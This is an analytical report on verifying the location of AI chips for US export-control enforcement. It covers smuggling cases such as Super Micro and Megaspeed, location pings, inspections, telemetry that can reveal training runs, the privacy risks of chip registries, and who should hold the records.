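In 2026, US prosecutors charged three men affiliated with Super Micro, including an executive and another senior employee, with conspiring to smuggle chips to China. According to Avellar and Grunewald's summary of the indictment, the men had already shipped the real servers when inspectors came to see the equipment. The inspectors allegedly saw non-working replicas, repackaged with manufacturer labels and serial-number stickers. One defendant allegedly posed as an assistant from the facility's local law firm.

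A replica without a working chip cannot sign a reply. With regular signed pings, every missing chip would have failed the check, and leaving a few real ones behind would not have covered for the rest, because each chip has its own key. The smugglers could have relayed the landmark's messages to the real chips in China, but the extra distance would have slowed the replies.

A facility-level location would have added little, because the inspectors already had the right building. They lacked proof that the machines in it were the ones on the export record. Avellar and Grunewald recommend that inspectors check the credentials of the company representatives on site against those submitted in advance, test whether the equipment works, and look for tampering with the labels. They also suggest having a powered-on chip attest as confirmation. Attestation would have exposed the replicas even if the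 defendants had explained the missing pings by saying the servers were awaiting a network connection.

### Chips in warehouses and in transit

An unpowered chip cannot respond to a location check, so the check cannot distinguish a chip in a Malaysian warehouse from one in a truck on its way to China. A more precise check would not help. An inspector could count the boxes in the warehouse, but the owner would first have to declare its address.

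*Where Are the Chips Now?* (Crawford, 2026) cites a Reuters report that about 600,000 Nvidia H200s, the largest reported stockpile, were in storage in Hong Kong, waiting for shipment to the mainland because Beijing had not approved large-scale imports. US export rules treat Hong Kong as part of China, as Morrison Foerster notes, so these chips are already in a destination of concern. But since January 2026, under BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), an exporter can get a license to sell H200s to China. Whether someone diverted the chips therefore depends on their licenses, which neither a country nor a street address would show.

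Law enforcement can also follow chips before anyone installs them. US authorities have secretly put tracking devices in some shipments they thought likely to go to China, according to a Reuters report quoted in Reason's *Trump's Tracking of AI Chip Shipments Exposes Flaws in His Export Control* (2025). A tracker works without the buyer's help, but it locates only the packaging or server in which agents hid it, and only in shipments they already suspected.

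Avellar and Grunewald suggest that BIS could also ask owners to send in chips chosen at random by serial number. The owner would have 24 to 48 hours to ship each one to a nearby US embassy, consulate or commercial office, where staff would examine and return it. This check works for chips in storage as well as those in use. If a company had diverted a tenth of its chips, a request for 30 would include at least one missing chip about 96% of the time.

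Avellar and Grunewald expect the burden to be small because data centers already replace faulty chips, about 0.45% a year in one study of 1,056 GPUs. At that rate, a site with 10,000 chips would replace about 45 a year, so 30 requests would be a noticeable addition. At a site with 1,000 chips, 30 requests would be more than six times the usual number of replacements. The deadline is a little generous, since a courier could fly a chip from Shenzhen to Kuala Lumpur in a few hours. They would require an established carrier such as FedEx to make this harder.

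### Megaspeed, a Singaporean company on paper

Bloomberg and *The New York Times* have reported that Megaspeed was Southeast Asia's largest importer of Nvidia hardware, with $4.6 billion of imports from 2022 to 2025, according to C4ADS, which thinks Megaspeed's ultimate owners may have ties to China. *After Jensen Huang's Testimony, Can Washington Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* (McGuire, 2026) describes the company's rapid rise, drawing partly on the *Times*'s reporting. In November 2023, three weeks after the Commerce Department tightened its rules to stop sales to Chinese-headquartered companies anywhere, a newly formed Singaporean entity took ownership of Megaspeed. Four days later, Megaspeed became a certified Nvidia cloud provider.

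McGuire writes that Megaspeed had no customers at the time and no experience running data centers, and it ended the year with $5.7 million in cash. It then won a large commitment from the Chinese company Alibaba, raised billions of dollars and spent billions on AI chips. Sellers shipped the chips without a license because Megaspeed was Singaporean on paper.

A country-level check could have helped establish whether the 50,000 chips that Nvidia could not find in its 2025 audit were still in Southeast Asia, which is disputed. If they were, all of them would have passed, whoever owned Megaspeed. A facility-level check would have shown which data centers held them, which McGuire wants investigators to establish. Neither check would have shown whether Megaspeed was a front for a Chinese owner.

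Nvidia reportedly put Megaspeed on an internal "do not sell" list in June 2025, but Megaspeed kept receiving chips from other Nvidia customers. McGuire suggests that one of them may have been Aivres, the US affiliate of Inspur, a Chinese server maker under US trade restrictions. Export rules do not stop companies from selling AI chips to Chinese firms inside the United States. The proposed Chip Security Act doesn't cover chips there either, so location checks would begin only once the chips were abroad, and chips in Singapore would pass.

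Selling a chip to a neighbor can also break the rules, because the license requirement for Chinese-headquartered buyers covers transfers within a country (Hogan Lovells, *BIS's new enforcement guidance clarifies license requirement*, 2026). A facility-level check would detect such a sale only if the servers moved, and even then it would not identify the new owner.

### Why the right country can hold the wrong user

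The license requirement for buyers with a headquarters or ultimate parent in China, another embargoed country or Macau dates from November 17, 2023. In January 2025 the Biden administration made it part of the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing scheme, and in May 2025 the Trump administration said it would not enforce the rule's new requirements. Companies then asked whether the older headquarters requirement still applied. On May 31, 2026, BIS's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* confirmed that it did.

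NTD's *US Takes Step to Halt Nvidia AI Chip Shipments to Chinese Firms* reports that subsidiaries of Chinese AI companies in places such as Malaysia may have been getting the best US chips for almost a year before the US moved to stop it. Tom's Hardware's *US closes loophole that allowed Chinese-owned subsidiaries located outside China* repeats a guess that one unnamed source gave the *South China Morning Post*, which put the number of chips in the hundreds of thousands. If that is roughly right, this route rivals smuggling in scale, but the evidence is thin.

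Knowing the owner may not be enough to identify a violation either. BIS added that genuine data-center operators who otherwise comply with export rules need not stop using, storing or servicing their chips because of the guidance, "until further notice." Two Chinese-owned data centers in Johor could therefore hold identical servers, though one received its chips in 2025 and may keep running them for now, while the other got its chips through an unlicensed sale in July 2026. An investigator would need the owner's identity, the date of the sale and any license to tell the two cases apart.

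### Renting chips abroad

BIS (2026) presented its November rule on remote access as a way to stop companies from using data centers in third countries to evade chip export restrictions. An operator in Johor renting 700 H100s to Chinese companies would be below the rule's threshold of about 750, but another 100 would put it above.

Morrison Foerster notes that the rule covers such changes after the original export, even if the chips' current holder had no part in that sale. The rule also adds up capacity across "linked data centers," which share resources over a network, so 400 H100s at each of two linked sites would count as 800. Data centers that were already over the threshold when the rule appeared have until mid-February 2027 to get a license or "face future export restrictions."

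Who rents the chips does not affect how they respond to a ping. Even knowing the exact building would not help much, because the same rack can serve a Malaysian bank in the morning and a Chinese AI company in the afternoon. Investigators need the operator's records of who rented which chips, and they need to know who ultimately owns each customer.

Avellar and Grunewald describe an audit that could supply part of this, though they proposed it before the November rule, for restrictions that BIS might impose in the future. The operator would go through its allocation logs and bills and calculate each customer's total computation:

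computation = peak speed of one chip × share of that speed in use × seconds × number of chips

For the November rule, the auditor would have to look at how many chips the operator had allocated to Chinese companies at any one time, not at this total. A customer that rents 800 H100s for one month can do as much computation as one that rents 400 for two months, but only the 800 exceed the threshold. The operator could also leave some allocations out of its logs. A trustworthy count of the chips at the facility would help, because the auditor could ask about any that were missing from the logs.

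Remote use can matter even when a chip is lawfully in China. Under a condition in the Federal Register text of the January 2026 rule, the Chinese buyer must screen its customers and prevent unauthorized remote access.

### How pings compare with other methods

Avellar and Grunewald rate ten ways to verify compliance that governments or companies could introduce within about a year. Their table sorts these methods by whether they check the chip's location, user or use.

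| Method | What it checks | Effectiveness | Access required |
|---|---|---|---|
| Export documentation checks | Location | Low | Not invasive |
| On-site inspections | Location | High | Invasive |
| Remote video inspections with fixed cameras | Location | Medium | Relatively invasive, for setup only |
| Video walkthroughs directed by an auditor | Location | Medium | Relatively invasive |
| Random return requests | Location | High | Relatively invasive |
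| Ping-based location verification | Location | High | Not invasive |
| Enhanced checks on customers | User | Medium | Not invasive |
| Audits of companies' customer checks | User | Medium | Not invasive |
| Comparing declared use with line of business | Use | Low | Not invasive |
| Audits of computing time supplied to customers | Use | Medium | Relatively invasive |

A "high" rating means that state-linked buyers, companies that use shell firms, and smuggling brokers would all find the method hard to evade. A "low" rating means that a moderately resourced adversary acting alone can defeat it. The ratings are the two researchers' judgments, which they did not test in practice. Calling pings "not invasive" seems generous, because an operator has to install software and let outside messages through its firewall.

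None of the four methods that check the user or the use is rated above medium. Under enhanced customer checks, exporters in high-risk cases would have to collect ownership records, the names of directors and major shareholders, and the addresses where the chips will be, then screen them against government lists. Avellar and Grunewald warn that these checks work before a sale but cannot monitor the customer afterward, and that commercial databases may miss complicated ownership. Comparing a buyer's declared use with its line of business fails if the buyer sets up or acquires a front company in a plausible industry.

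A CSET report judged methods for locating chips by whether they are verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable. Jacob Feldgoise, who co-wrote it, says in *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner 2026) that only pings and physical inspections meet all four criteria. Video inspections, mail-in inspections, inventory software, GPS and methods that infer location from a chip's network connections all fall short on security, and some also fall short on verifiability or accuracy.

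The two assessments disagree most about mail-in inspections, which are much the same as Avellar and Grunewald's return requests. Avellar and Grunewald rate them highly effective, while CSET finds them insufficiently secure. The disagreement matters because a return request is one of the few methods that could find a chip missing from a warehouse. Which assessment is right probably depends on how reliably embassy staff could spot a swapped serial number and how quickly a smuggler could get a chip back from China, both of which BIS could test.

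In CSET's simulations of more than 10 million varied scenarios, physical inspections never found more diverted chips per dollar than pings did. This strongly supports using pings to find missing chips, although an inspector can also learn who is running the site. CSET proposes letting companies choose any method that meets the criteria at first, then having BIS decide after a testing period whether to require a particular one.

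The report endorses location checks with reservations, concluding that "significant shortcomings" limit their effectiveness and net value. Feldgoise expects the checks to generate leads and make smuggling more expensive, but says that nobody can know how much smuggling the extra cost would deter. BIS already gets leads from trade and licensing data, intelligence, industry tips, companies' own disclosures and visits abroad, so the value of pings depends on how many additional cases they would reveal.

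### Does location mean anything without context?

Hoefer (2025), a government relations strategist in Washington, argues in *Why Tracking The Location Of AI Chips Is a Mirage* that a chip's location is "only meaningful in context," because a GPU in Singapore could be running cloud services for an American company or training models for an intermediary with ties to China. He would prefer better customer vetting, closer oversight of resellers, monitoring of cloud infrastructure and cooperation with allies. Shao (2026) argues that the Chip Security Act's ambiguous language and weak enforcement could defeat its purpose and harm the US chip industry.

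Hoefer's example describes Megaspeed well, and the November rule makes his distinction legally important. But the example concerns a chip in a permitted country. If a chip exported to Singapore is found in Shenzhen without a license, its location is itself the violation and is enough to open a case.

Supporters of location checks mostly make a more modest claim than the one he attacks. AI Frontiers describes the checks as an early signal that would help BIS act faster and choose better targets, and IAPS expects location data to help regulators focus their investigations. Dorsey (2026), in *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem*, concedes that perfect security may be impossible but thinks the checks would make evasion costlier and easier to detect. Erich Grunewald makes an even narrower claim in Transformer, that officials could confirm that a chip is no farther away than its intended buyer.

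Smuggling, the route that a country-level check can address, probably gives China more computing power than remote access does. Epoch AI's median estimate is that smuggled chips make up around a third of China's AI computing power, while Grunewald thinks that smuggled and remotely accessed chips together make up almost half. Based on these rough figures, smuggling would account for about two-thirds of the computing power that China gets by these two routes. That share could fall if checks pushed Chinese companies from smuggling chips toward renting them remotely.

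The customer checks Hoefer prefers also have weaknesses. Megaspeed became a certified Nvidia provider despite its short history and small balance sheet. In the Super Micro case, the alleged conspirators included people at the company responsible for the vetting. Customer checks and location checks fail in different circumstances, which is a good reason to use both.

The harder problem is that chips that pass the check may escape inspection. Suppose that, of 100 data centers, five have sent their chips to China and five have secretly come under Chinese ownership, and BIS can inspect ten a year. If it chose them at random, it would find one offender on average, equally likely to be a smuggler or a hidden owner. Suppose instead that pings flag 12 sites, the five smugglers and seven others with network faults. If BIS inspected ten of those, it would find about four of the five smugglers and none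 of the hidden owners.

If inspectors reserved two visits for sites chosen at random from the 88 that passed, they would find a hidden owner only about once in nine years. They would do better to choose those sites using corporate and financial records. Such records showed that Megaspeed got a new owner just after a rule change and had $5.7 million in cash at the end of that year, before it went on to buy billions of dollars' worth of chips.

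## What finer location data reveals about operators and customers

Detailed location records would help investigators find hidden owners, but they would also describe the business of every lawful operator. A chip's current location reveals fairly little, and most of the exposure comes from keeping the records over time and matching them with other data.

The table below lists what someone holding the records could learn at each level of detail. "Demonstrated" means researchers or companies have already drawn the same kind of conclusion, though often from data other than a chip registry. "Reasoned" means the conclusion follows from what the records would contain, but apparently no one has published a test of it.

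| Level of detail | What a holder could learn | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Country | How many chips each operator has in each country | Reasoned, by simple counting |
| Metropolitan area | Which cities an operator works in, and the building if it has only one there | Reasoned |
| Facility | Address and approximate power capacity | Demonstrated |
| Facility, with dates | When the operator expands | Demonstrated |
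| Facility, with dates | Outages and equipment moves | Reasoned |
| Chip identity over time | Whether a machine is one seen before | Demonstrated |
| Chip identity over time | Resales, shared suppliers and groups of connected chips | Reasoned |
| Telemetry, every second or faster | Whether a chip is training a model | Demonstrated |
| Telemetry, every minute | When a large training run starts and ends | Reasoned |
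| Customer | Whether a signed statement came from a particular customer's rented machine | Demonstrated |
| Customer | Who is renting a given chip, after a match with other records | Reasoned |

### From a country to an address

Even if each record gives only a country, anyone holding the records can count how many chips an operator has there. Nvidia already knows most of these totals for chips it sells directly, but not for chips sold through resellers. A rival could use the totals to estimate how much capacity the operator has to rent out.

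Pings are unlikely to locate a chip much more precisely than its metropolitan area. CSET puts their accuracy at about 20 miles (32 kilometers) at best, according to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026). A circle of that size around Johor Bahru contains many data centers. But if an operator has only one site in the area, the circle is enough to identify the building, because anyone can find the address on the operator's website or in a planning permit.

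A facility-level record gives the site's address, and the number of chips there shows roughly how much electricity the site needs. Dated records also show when the operator added chips, which servers it moved and how long each outage lasted. Operators like to announce expansions, so the outages are probably more sensitive.

### Following one chip over time

*Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (2025) reports that an Nvidia GPU keeps the same identity key for life, and Nvidia's *GPU Claims* lists a "universal entity ID" in the GPU's attestation results. Neither smugglers nor honest owners can easily remove such an identity, so anyone with records from several years can follow the chip from one owner to the next.

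If 500 chips appear under one operator's account until May and under another's from July, the second operator has probably bought or leased them from the first, which may be upgrading or short of cash. If two operators received chips with neighboring serial numbers in the same week, they may share a distributor, though this is weaker evidence because it depends on how Nvidia numbers and ships its chips.

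Attestation can also show which chips work together. An NVSwitch is a chip that connects GPUs, and its attestation result can list identifiers for those connections, according to Nvidia's *nvSwitch Claims*. This list is optional and reveals only the GPUs attached to that switch. To find a larger cluster, someone would have to look for chips that arrived on the same day or regularly went offline together.

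Companies already recognize individual machines this way. Some Intel processors each have a unique platform ID, which they give to every protected virtual machine they run, and Google publishes a registry of the IDs of its own machines. Flashbots, a blockchain software company, can check with one web request whether a machine is in a Google data center or "potentially someone's basement." The sample entry in Google's *TDX CVM attestation and provenance* gives a region and the date Google last issued the machine's certificates, but no address. Phala, a smaller cloud company, advertises that anyone can confirm the physical location of each of its servers and that it can detect hardware that has moved.

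Even if the serial number were hidden, a customer could in principle recognize a GPU it had rented before. The timing method that Alpay and Alpay used on rented GPUs requires neither Nvidia's keys nor administrator rights.

### What telemetry shows about the work

Rahman and Tajdari argue in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (2026) that regulators need more than registration and location to know what chips are doing. They collected nine readings, including power draw, temperature and memory use, once a second during 1,404 runs on nine GPU models. The runs included training, serving a finished model to users (inference), and other work such as cryptocurrency mining. Their classifier distinguished training from everything else with 98.2% accuracy and needed only about five seconds of data.

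Training is hard to disguise because it uses about three times as much energy as serving for the same amount of text. In training, after the model processes the text, the chip also has to work out how to adjust the model, which takes about twice as much computation as the processing.

Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, measured power with a probe around the cables feeding a single H200. The probe took 10 million readings a second while the chip ran 17 language models and 25 non-AI workloads. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) considers using one power meter for a whole data center. Chips that train a model together alternate between computing and exchanging results about once a second, so the building's power use rises and falls in the same rhythm. Kimpson et al. tested the method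 only on simulated data.

| Experiment | Data | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Rahman and Tajdari | Nine readings from each GPU, once a second | 98.2% accuracy for training against all other work |
| Gargiulo and Kulp | 930 five-second power recordings from one H200 | 97% accuracy for training, serving and non-AI work |
| Kimpson and colleagues | Simulated power of a data center, in five-minute windows | At least 96% of training detected, with 1% false alarms |

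Of the three, only Rahman and Tajdari used readings like those Fleet Intelligence collects, and they took them about once a second, while Fleet Intelligence exports them once a minute by default. Kimpson and his colleagues look for a once-a-second rhythm, and their method needs at least two readings a second. Apparently nobody has published a test at Fleet Intelligence's default rate.

Long training runs would probably still be visible. Training typically keeps thousands of chips at or near full power for days to months, according to *AI Data Centers Meet Electrical Grids* (2026). Rahman and Tajdari cite measurements from Microsoft's data centers in which serving used less power than training. A competitor who saw an AI company's 10,000 chips go to full power in March and drop back in June could guess that a new model was coming.

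False alarms would not make a large training run much harder to detect. Rahman and Tajdari's classifier mistook other work for training about 3% of the time, so in a building with 12,000 chips that were all serving users, roughly 360 might look like training at any moment, while a large run would show up on thousands of chips at once.

Rahman and Tajdari call their readings "privacy-preserving" because they do not include the model, its training data or its design settings, but other researchers have inferred design settings from similar data. *Energon* (2025) used fluctuations in GPU power and temperature to identify the family of a pretrained transformer, the type of model behind most chatbots, with an average accuracy of more than 89%. It also classified features such as the number of layers with 100% accuracy. *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024) cites earlier classifiers that distinguished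 ten model architectures with 95% accuracy, using data from an MIT supercomputer.

In response to *Energon*, Nvidia recommended turning off telemetry on GPUs that several customers share and on those used for confidential computing, according to *Privacy Leakage from Recurrent State in LLM Inference* (2026). That paper tries to recover the customer's own data, specifically private content that a model has retained, from a chip's total power draw. Both attacks read the measurements on the machine itself, presumably far more often than once a minute, so they don't show that Fleet Intelligence's records leak as much. They do show that power readings need more protection than one might expect.

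An operator who wanted to keep its training private from whoever held the records would have few good options. Gargiulo and Kulp tried four ways of disguising training as serving, and these slowed training by 28% to 69%. Faking the telemetry would take far fewer resources, but an honest operator wouldn't do that, so telemetry would reveal the most about the companies that regulators have the least reason to watch.

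### When a customer becomes identifiable

Some customers want proof of where their computations run. A hospital that must keep patient data in its own country under data-residency rules needs to know only the country. A customer worried about tampering needs to know who runs the building, because people there may have physical access to the machine. *Proof of Cloud* (Rezabek, Kilbourn and colleagues, 2025) notes that researchers have used physical access and equipment costing less than $1,000 to break into confidential virtual machines, which are rented machines whose memory the processor encrypts.

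A customer who requests this proof can leave a record with Nvidia. Nvidia states in the privacy notice for its attestation service that it collects IP addresses along with each GPU's unique identity and certificates. The address will usually belong to the operator if the request comes from the rented machine, but a request from the customer's own network gives Nvidia an address that may lead to the customer, together with the identity of the exact chip it is using. This is an inference from the notice, and there is no public evidence that Nvidia links customers to chips in this way.

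Customers can also identify themselves by enrolling their rented chips in Fleet Intelligence, which Nvidia offers to cloud tenants as well as to owners and operators.

Google's system links signed statements to customers by design. Each signed statement from a confidential virtual machine contains a hash (a digital fingerprint) of the customer's project number, the machine's zone and its ID. These values can't be read directly from the hash, but anyone who already has all three can confirm that they match, as Google demonstrates. If the customer shows statements from the same machine to two companies, the companies can also compare hashes and discover that they are dealing with the same customer.

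Most customers never ask for attestation, so they become identifiable only when someone combines the chip records with other data, most obviously the operator's rental records. The November rule on remote access gives operators a reason to combine these records themselves, to keep their Chinese customers below its threshold. Morrison Foerster advises operators with several sites to consider separating the computing they supply to companies from embargoed countries and Macau from what they supply to other customers. If an operator did so, anyone who knew which building a chip was in would know which group its user belonged to.

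### An invented registry of 20,000 chips

Suppose an operator has 20,000 Nvidia B200 chips, with 12,000 in Johor, 6,000 in Cyberjaya (near Kuala Lumpur) and 2,000 in Jakarta. A country-level record would show 18,000 in Malaysia and 2,000 in Indonesia.

The facility-level record adds the addresses and shows that the operator depends on one building for 60% of its capacity. It also gives a good idea of the operator's costs. A server with eight B200s draws up to about 14.3 kilowatts. Epoch AI's *Methodology* adds 14% for other computing equipment, which brings the total to about 24 megawatts in Johor and 41 megawatts across the three sites. At Epoch AI's average of $38 billion per gigawatt, the sites cost roughly $1.5 billion.

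Now suppose the registry also keeps the date of every reply. Over one year, the notable changes are:

| Date | Change in the registry |
|---|---|
| March 2 | 3,072 new chips appear in Johor |
| June 8 | 4,096 new chips appear in Johor |
| September 7 | 4,832 new chips appear in Johor |
| October 5–12 | 1,000 chips go silent in Cyberjaya and reappear in Jakarta |
| November 10–11 | All 6,000 chips in Cyberjaya are silent |

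A competitor could learn from this that the operator adds a larger batch about every three months, and might expect another in December. The move to Jakarta suggests growing demand in Indonesia, although the operator may just have needed the space in Cyberjaya. The two silent days in November look like an outage, which a competitor could mention to the operator's customers even if only the connection to the landmark failed.

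None of this identifies a customer, but governments often publish the contracts they award, and C4ADS used such contracts to identify buyers in China. Suppose a Malaysian ministry publishes a contract with this operator for 4,096 B200s from mid-June, without saying where they are. Only the June batch matches both the number and the date, so the ministry's work probably runs in the Johor building. Anyone with the registry could then follow those chips through later outages and moves and, with telemetry, guess whether they are training a model.

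The match could be wrong, because the operator might have put the ministry on older chips and given the new ones to somebody else. Smaller customers would be much harder to find this way, since hundreds of them might rent eight chips in the same month.

The operator's allocation log connects each server to a customer, so BIS would not have to guess. It could use the log to find a Chinese company renting 512 of the B200s, well above the roughly 330 that would reach the November threshold. The log would also expose every other customer.

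### What anyone can already find out

The addresses, sizes and construction dates of many large data centers are already public. Epoch AI finds them through news reports, satellite images and local permits. Rows of cooling equipment and backup generators distinguish data centers from warehouses, and the number and size of the cooling fans indicate how much power the computers inside can use. Air-quality permits often list the generators. For one building at OpenAI's data center in Abilene, Texas, six sources gave power estimates between 139 and 190 megawatts. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* notes that the research firm SemiAnalysis sells a similar analysis to companies.

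A facility-level registry would therefore reveal little new about the location or size of a site like Abilene. It would reveal more about smaller operators abroad. Epoch AI estimates that its database covers 46% of the world's AI computing capacity, with a 90% range of 30% to 79%, and most of the listed sites are in the United States. Epoch AI also warns that many data centers below 100 megawatts may be missing. All three sites in the invented registry are far below that size. They are also the kind of sites that the new Fleet Intelligence requirement affects, because Nvidia is imposing it on non-U.S. "neoclouds," companies that specialize in renting out AI chips.

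Public sources are also much less informative about what happens inside a building. Satellite images can show that a roof is finished, but not that 1,000 chips left last week or who uses the chips. Even after analyzing a site thoroughly, Epoch AI sometimes can't tell which company uses it or how much of the site that company uses, and the contracts are often secret. Daily chip records would add the most information here, particularly if someone combined them with rental data.

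### Military, government and dissident users

The Center for Cybersecurity Policy, a US policy group, warned in response to the 2025 bills that attackers might exploit a location mechanism to find chips in government, military and critical-infrastructure systems. Hoefer also fears a "global digital footprint" that gives away sensitive sites. Neither cites a case of this happening. Because the June 2026 amendment excludes chips inside the United States, the concern now applies mainly to allied governments and to American facilities abroad.

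The harm from a stolen location record depends on its precision. From a country-level record, attackers would learn that Japan's defense ministry has chips in Japan, which they could easily guess. A facility-level record could give them an address and a rough measure of the site's importance. Keeping the chips off the internet might not help, because the audits that replaced pings would also record an address. A regulator's list of offline sites could even help attackers find military ones.

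Governments that rent from commercial operators face the problem shown in the invented registry, because their published contracts can make them easier to identify than private customers. A defense ministry could omit the number of chips and the start date from its announcement, but procurement rules might require it to include them.

Dissidents are unlikely to own AI chips, but they might rent one for a few hours to transcribe interviews without sending the recordings to an AI company. Authorities who had the operator's billing records might already have the dissidents' names. A chip registry would not identify them, but it could show which building the machine was in, and so which country's police could seize it.

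Confidential computing would help protect the recordings from the operator. But a careful user would request attestation before uploading anything. If that request went to Nvidia from the user's own connection, Nvidia would receive the user's IP address and the chip's identity. Someone who rented an ordinary machine and never checked it would leave no such record with Nvidia.

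## Who receives the records, and the objections to that

Nvidia already holds a location record for every server enrolled in Fleet Intelligence, and will keep doing so whether or not Congress passes the Chip Security Act. The act does not settle who should hold the results of location checks. The main candidates are the chip designer, BIS, a third party that BIS certifies, the operator, and the authorities of the country where the chip is. The June amendment in the U.S. House of Representatives would have Commerce ask for public comment on "how information should be securely shared between entities."

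### Five possible holders

Most of the entries below are inferences from each holder's business and legal position.

| Holder | What it would see | Who could make it disclose | Its own interest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip designer | Everything its monitoring software collects, plus its sales records | BIS, Congress, US courts | Sells chips to the operators it checks |
| BIS | Whatever it demands from companies | Congress | Enforces US export policy |
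| Certified third party | Chip identities, network addresses and response times | BIS, as a condition of certification; courts where it is based | Earns fees from checks |
| Operator | Everything, including its customers' names | Host country; BIS, through license conditions | Keeping its customers and its supply of chips |
| Host-country authorities | Whatever local law lets them demand | Their own courts and parliament | Attracting data centers and limiting foreign access to them |

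Lawful operators would probably prefer to keep their own records, because doing so exposes nothing new. This arrangement is also the easiest for a smuggler to abuse, so the June amendment would accept periodic declarations only from American companies, their subsidiaries and others that Commerce considers reliable.

BIS would have no sales to protect, but Transformer describes the agency's resources as "extremely constrained," and a record of every exported chip would need constant updating. The amendment borrows a confidentiality provision, section 1761(h), from the Export Control Reform Act. The provision protects companies' information from public-records requests, but the Commerce Secretary can release the information if he determines that this is in the national interest, and committees of Congress can ask for it.

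A host government can enter a building and question its owner without negotiating with anyone. It may also want the information to enforce its own rules, such as the permit requirement Malaysia's trade ministry announced in July 2025 for exporting or transshipping high-performance American AI chips. But a government that has courted data centers may not be eager to find smugglers in them, and some customers would worry more about the local police having the address than about BIS having it.

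### Nvidia's requirement for overseas cloud providers

On November 30, 2026, Nvidia announced that it would require non-US neoclouds to use Fleet Intelligence. Nvidia's release describes the software as letting customers verify the identity and location of their products "for BIS audits." The company will also keep checking shipments at customers' sites. It is hiring a chief compliance officer and has appointed a vice president for global intelligence, whose team will deal with US intelligence and national security officials.

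The announcement does not give a start date for the requirement, define a neocloud, or specify how BIS would get the records. The wording suggests that an operator would show BIS its own data, perhaps in the signed inventory report that Fleet Intelligence can produce. But Nvidia has the same data, and its chief executive, Jensen Huang, has committed the company to sharing information with the US government. An operator should therefore assume that BIS could get the record from either the operator or Nvidia.

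EconoTimes reports that the system checks whether chips are at "authorized locations." If so, Nvidia needs to know where each chip is supposed to be as well as where it appears to be.

Nvidia probably enforces the requirement mainly through its control over future sales, since an operator can still remove a server from the service with one command. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia* relays a report that cloud providers must join the monitoring program to qualify as official Nvidia partners. That would give a company that plans to buy more chips a strong incentive to join, but would have little effect on a shell company that plans to disappear.

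The requirement would have covered Megaspeed, but it would not cover an American neocloud's data centers abroad, a university, or a trading company that forwards servers without installing them.

### What Huang told the Senate

Three days after the announcement, Huang testified before the Senate Banking Committee. According to *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security* (Mollman, 2026), he told Senator Scott, "Regretfully, I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it." In 2025 he had claimed there was no evidence of diversion.

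In his written testimony, *Statement of Jensen Huang* (2026), Huang presented Fleet Intelligence as technology to "detect and prevent chip smuggling," but added that "no company alone can stop smuggling." He did not mention the Chip Security Act. He wrote that he had not believed Megaspeed was diverting chips and that Nvidia was still investigating.

The Megaspeed case shows the problem with leaving the records with the chip designer. Outsiders have only Nvidia's word that it found nearly all of the 50,000 missing chips. Nvidia may well be right, but it had billions of dollars in sales to protect.

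Nvidia has also fought export restrictions. Faisal reports that in 2025 the company successfully lobbied to keep the Gain AI Act, an earlier chip-export measure, out of the defense bill. Nvidia still earned $2.4 billion last quarter selling less advanced chips to China, though it has told investors to expect no revenue from the country.

Senators seemed reluctant to rely on Nvidia. Scott asked whether "supposedly American companies" could be trusted with such technology "without perpetual oversight" (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). He also said he would demand that Nvidia preserve every document even tangentially related to the matter. That would presumably include location records for any customer the committee suspects of smuggling.

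The committee also questioned Huang about his relationship with a former Megaspeed executive whom US intelligence officials reportedly suspect of ties to Chinese intelligence. Huang denies giving her sensitive or confidential information. Nvidia's board says an independent investigation will continue into reports that a foreign intelligence effort targeted him, according to IANS's *Nvidia tightens checks on overseas AI chips* (2026). Whatever the investigation finds, foreign intelligence services already have good reasons to target Nvidia, and a database of where its customers keep their chips would give them another.

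### CSET's case for one responsible body

Suppose a distributor sells a server to a reseller in Singapore, which sells it to a company in Johor, which sells it to a smuggler. If each owner had to report on its own chips, the smuggler would be the one who had to report, and the earlier owners could truthfully say they had sold the server.

CSET recommends making a single entity responsible for knowing every chip's intended location and verifying it, even after several resales. That entity could be BIS, the chip designers or trusted third parties. In 2024, IAPS similarly suggested a central registry for regulators.

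A central list would also prevent some false alarms. If a chip in Kuala Lumpur stopped answering its usual landmark because its owner had lawfully sold it to a company in Brazil, the responsible body could look up the new location and ping the chip from there. Every seller would still need to report resales. If a smuggler didn't report one, the old location would stay on the list and the chip would fail its next check.

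CSET's second recommendation is to have a third party certified by BIS run the landmark servers and the servers that collect the results, to avoid conflicts of interest. Nvidia would then no longer judge whether its own customers had passed the location check.

These two recommendations are compatible, because the third party could time the chips' replies without knowing who owned the chips. It would need each chip's identity and network address, but it could report the results to whoever kept the list of owners and intended locations. If one company did both jobs, a single breach could expose the whole fleet.

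The certified companies do not exist yet. Avellar and Grunewald, who discuss independent auditors for export controls, note that BIS has no accreditation system for them. It is also unclear who would pay the certified companies. If operators chose and paid their own, a strict company would risk losing business to a lenient one. Having chip designers pay would create a similar problem, and BIS would need money from Congress to pay the fees itself.

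Companies that might want the work of verifying chip locations are already taking part in the debate. *The Chip Security Act*, a report that the location-verification company GeoComply produced with the American Security Fund, argues for technical enforcement of export controls and promises to explain how to detect diversion "at scale." GeoComply may be right, but it would be odd to let a prospective contractor decide how many checks are necessary.

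### Whether the industry can do it

The Semiconductor Industry Association complained that the act's tracking mandates were "new, untested, and potentially infeasible." According to Newsroom America, Representative Foster told MIT Technology Review in November that the reaction of Nvidia's representatives in technical discussions was "yeah, of course we can do this," but that they never put this view in writing. Nvidia did not respond to the magazine's request to confirm this.

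Foster's account is secondhand, and as a cosponsor he wants the bill to pass. He is also a former particle physicist who has designed computer chips. Reuters' *US lawmaker targets Nvidia chip smuggling* reports that independent technical experts agreed with him that the technology to track chips was readily available and that much of it was already in Nvidia's products.

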